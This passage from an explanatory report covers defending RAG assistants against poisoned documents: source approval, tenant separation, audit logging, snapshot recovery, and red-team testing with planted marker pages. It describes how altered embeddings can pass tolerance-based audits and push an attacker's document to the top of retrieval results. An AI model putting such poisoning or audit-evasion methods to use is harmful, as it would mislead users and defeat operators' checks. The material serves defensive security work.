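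| Audits of the index against its sources | Action before discovery, for entries that don't match a source | False text in the source itself |
| Snapshots and rollback | Action before discovery, by speeding up the repair | Answers that people have already used |
| Limits on actions | Action by the assistant itself | People who act on what they read |

None of these controls addresses the reranker or the model's reliance on retrieved text. The filters and model-side defences described earlier are meant to do so, with mixed results.

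*Source approval* would help the support assistant most. Instead of ticket summaries, the company could index only answers that its staff have written or checked, so customers could no longer write to the index. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to use only authoritative sources where possible and to check data for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in. RAND's *Data Provenance* likewise recommends trust filters so that a RAG system answers only from vetted documents. Neither source reports a trial of these measures. Trail of Bits adds that a company shouldn't rely on a forum's moderators to vet content, since their goals may differ from its own. The only quality filter that the firm found in the audited chatbot skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score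 of zero or less, so an answer needed just one net upvote to get through.

Approval is harder for the wiki, because its value comes from letting everyone edit. The company can keep the wiki open but have the policy assistant index only pages that six HR employees can edit, which cuts the number of possible writers from 600 to six. This costs almost nothing and should greatly reduce the chance of an attacker planting a poisoned page. The reduction will probably be less than 99%, since an attacker could still steal an HR employee's password or persuade one of them that the rule has changed.

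*Separation of tenants* should include separate servers as well as separate settings. Trail of Bits found a flaw in software for the Weaviate vector database that could have let users of a public chatbot read an internal collection on the same server. They could not have changed anything, and Weaviate's developers have fixed the flaw. But a company that puts its public and internal assistants on different servers doesn't depend on such fixes.

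*Limits on actions* matter for the support assistant because it can approve refunds. A false return policy would do less damage if the ordinary order system decided who qualifies and the assistant only passed on the request. The assistant would still tell customers about the false policy, and the company might feel obliged to honour it.

Researchers have studied these controls much less than attacks. Xu and colleagues found only four papers mainly about protecting the document store, recording where its contents came from, or repairing it, compared with 42 on ways to put malicious content into it.

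### Finding and undoing the damage

Recovery starts with knowing which document produced the false answer. Filters that protect a single answer don't help much with this. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) points out that they often don't identify what the operator should remove from the store after an incident.

With good logs, an investigator can tell whether a false answer came from a document or was made up by the model, and can trace the document to the person or program that wrote it. The OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* recommends recording every document that someone adds, changes or deletes, together with its source, the account responsible, the time and a hash of the content. For each question, the system should also record which chunks reached the model. The guide also advises switching on the database's own audit log, because an intruder who connects directly to the database leaves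 no entry in the ingestion software's log. It suggests logging identifiers and hashes instead of full text, so that documents can't leak through the log.

The NSA's guidance goes further and calls for an append-only record of changes, with each revision digitally signed by whoever made it. This would stop an employee from denying an edit.

Precise records also limit how much an operator has to remove. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) reports a trial in which an operator hides suspect entries in a store that keeps taking in new documents. Hiding everything from the same source caught all the poison, but with collateral removal of about 83%. Hiding only the same import batch reduced this to about 43%, and hiding the exact items, which requires a record of each item's origin, reduced it to zero. The experiments in *CleanBase* found that losing legitimate documents does little harm if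 others contain the same information, which is not the case in a company wiki that states each rule only once.

The same trial found that hiding an entry doesn't always work at once. When Milvus Lite, a small database, applied the restriction during the search, 29–48% of test searches still returned entries immediately after they were hidden. When the software instead filtered the results after the search, no hidden entries came back. An operator dealing with a dangerous false answer should therefore repeat the question after removing the document.

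For the open database, the operator has no trustworthy logs and must compare the whole store with the original manuals. Comparing the text is straightforward, but checking the embeddings is harder than it sounds. Recomputing an embedding on different hardware, or even in a different batch size, can give slightly different numbers, so auditors usually accept a stored embedding if it is close enough to the recomputed one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, worked out how much room this gives an attacker. Let $m(q)$ be the gap, measured as an angle, between the correct chunk and its nearest competitor for a question $q$ that the search normally gets right. If the audit accepts any embedding with a cosine similarity of at least $\tau$ to the recomputed one, the share of questions that an attacker can hijack is

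$$\mathrm{HR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[m(q) < \arccos \tau\big]$$

where $Q$ is the set of such questions. Suppose the correct chunk lies 40 degrees from the question and its competitor 45 degrees. A threshold of 0.99 sounds strict, but it lets an attacker turn the competitor by 8 degrees, which brings it to 37 degrees and into first place.

The gaps were small in all five test collections. A threshold that allowed for the rounding differences between a full-precision and an 8-bit version of a small embedding model left 98–100% of questions exposed. Compression increases the exposure because many databases store only an approximation of each embedding, and an audit must allow for the resulting error. In one heavily compressed index of 57,638 documents, every altered vector passed the audit, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the targets.

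Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's remedy includes replacing the stored values with the verifier's own. An operator who has recomputed all the embeddings should likewise replace the stored ones with them, not just compare the two sets.

Signing each entry as it enters the database can prevent some of this work, and *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) provides free software for it. Operators have to add such a check themselves because none of the seven major vector stores Wanger surveyed had one built in.

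Restoring a snapshot is a quicker way to recover, but only if the snapshot predates the attack. If the index had been poisoned for 90 days, the wiki's operator would have to restore a copy more than 90 days old and lose every legitimate update since. Correcting the wiki page and reindexing it would be simpler. Snapshots are more useful for the support assistant, whose ticket summaries may exist nowhere else.

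### Testing with a harmless marker document

An operator can replace some of the guesses with measurements by planting a harmless document in the live wiki. This could be a page about borrowing an office telescope that doesn't exist, which nobody will ask about by accident. The page would use an invented code word as the name of the booking form.

AppSec Labs' *rag and context security testing*, a security firm's guide, lists what such a test requires: write access to a source the system indexes, a second account to ask the question, an index the operator can rebuild, and the operator's agreement. The tester needs the second account to check whether one person's text reaches another person's answer.

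The OWASP AI Exchange's *5. AI security testing* recommends sending the document through the real ingestion path, by a route an attacker could realistically use. For the three deployments, that would be an ordinary wiki edit, a customer ticket and an attempt to connect to the database from outside the company without a password. The last test should end there whether or not the server accepts the connection, since a successful connection is already enough reason to close the port.

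The tester should check the search results before looking at the answer. If the marker never appears in the results, either the ingestion path rejected it or the search ranked it too low, and the tester can't tell from a good answer how the model handles false text. The tester should also note how long the page takes to become searchable, which is the time available for reviewing new pages.

Next, the tester deletes the page and asks the question again, both immediately and over the following days. The OWASP guide advises confirming that a deletion reaches the index and any cached results, not just the original source. This check would have exposed the gap that Trail of Bits found.

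No genuine page covers the same subject as the telescope page, so the tester can't use it to measure how often the system favours a false document over a true one. That test needs a false statement about a real subject, planted in a private copy of the system where no employee will read it. The tester could plant wrong canteen opening hours there, then do the same with other harmless facts and ask about each in several wordings. The copy should use the same model, settings and filters as the live system, but be unable to send messages or approve payments. Some planted pages should be only loosely related to the question, because a reranker or keyword search can bring up unexpected chunks.

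Because a model's answers vary, the tester should report a rate and not a single pass or fail. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If none of $n$ independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence. That is 14% after 20 trials and 3% after 100. Asking one question 100 times doesn't count as 100 independent trials, for the same reason that the 49 questions about parental leave don't.

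The wiki's operator can replace Korn's 32.8% in the formula with the measured rate and take the number of target questions from the query logs, but can still only guess how likely somebody is to attempt an attack.
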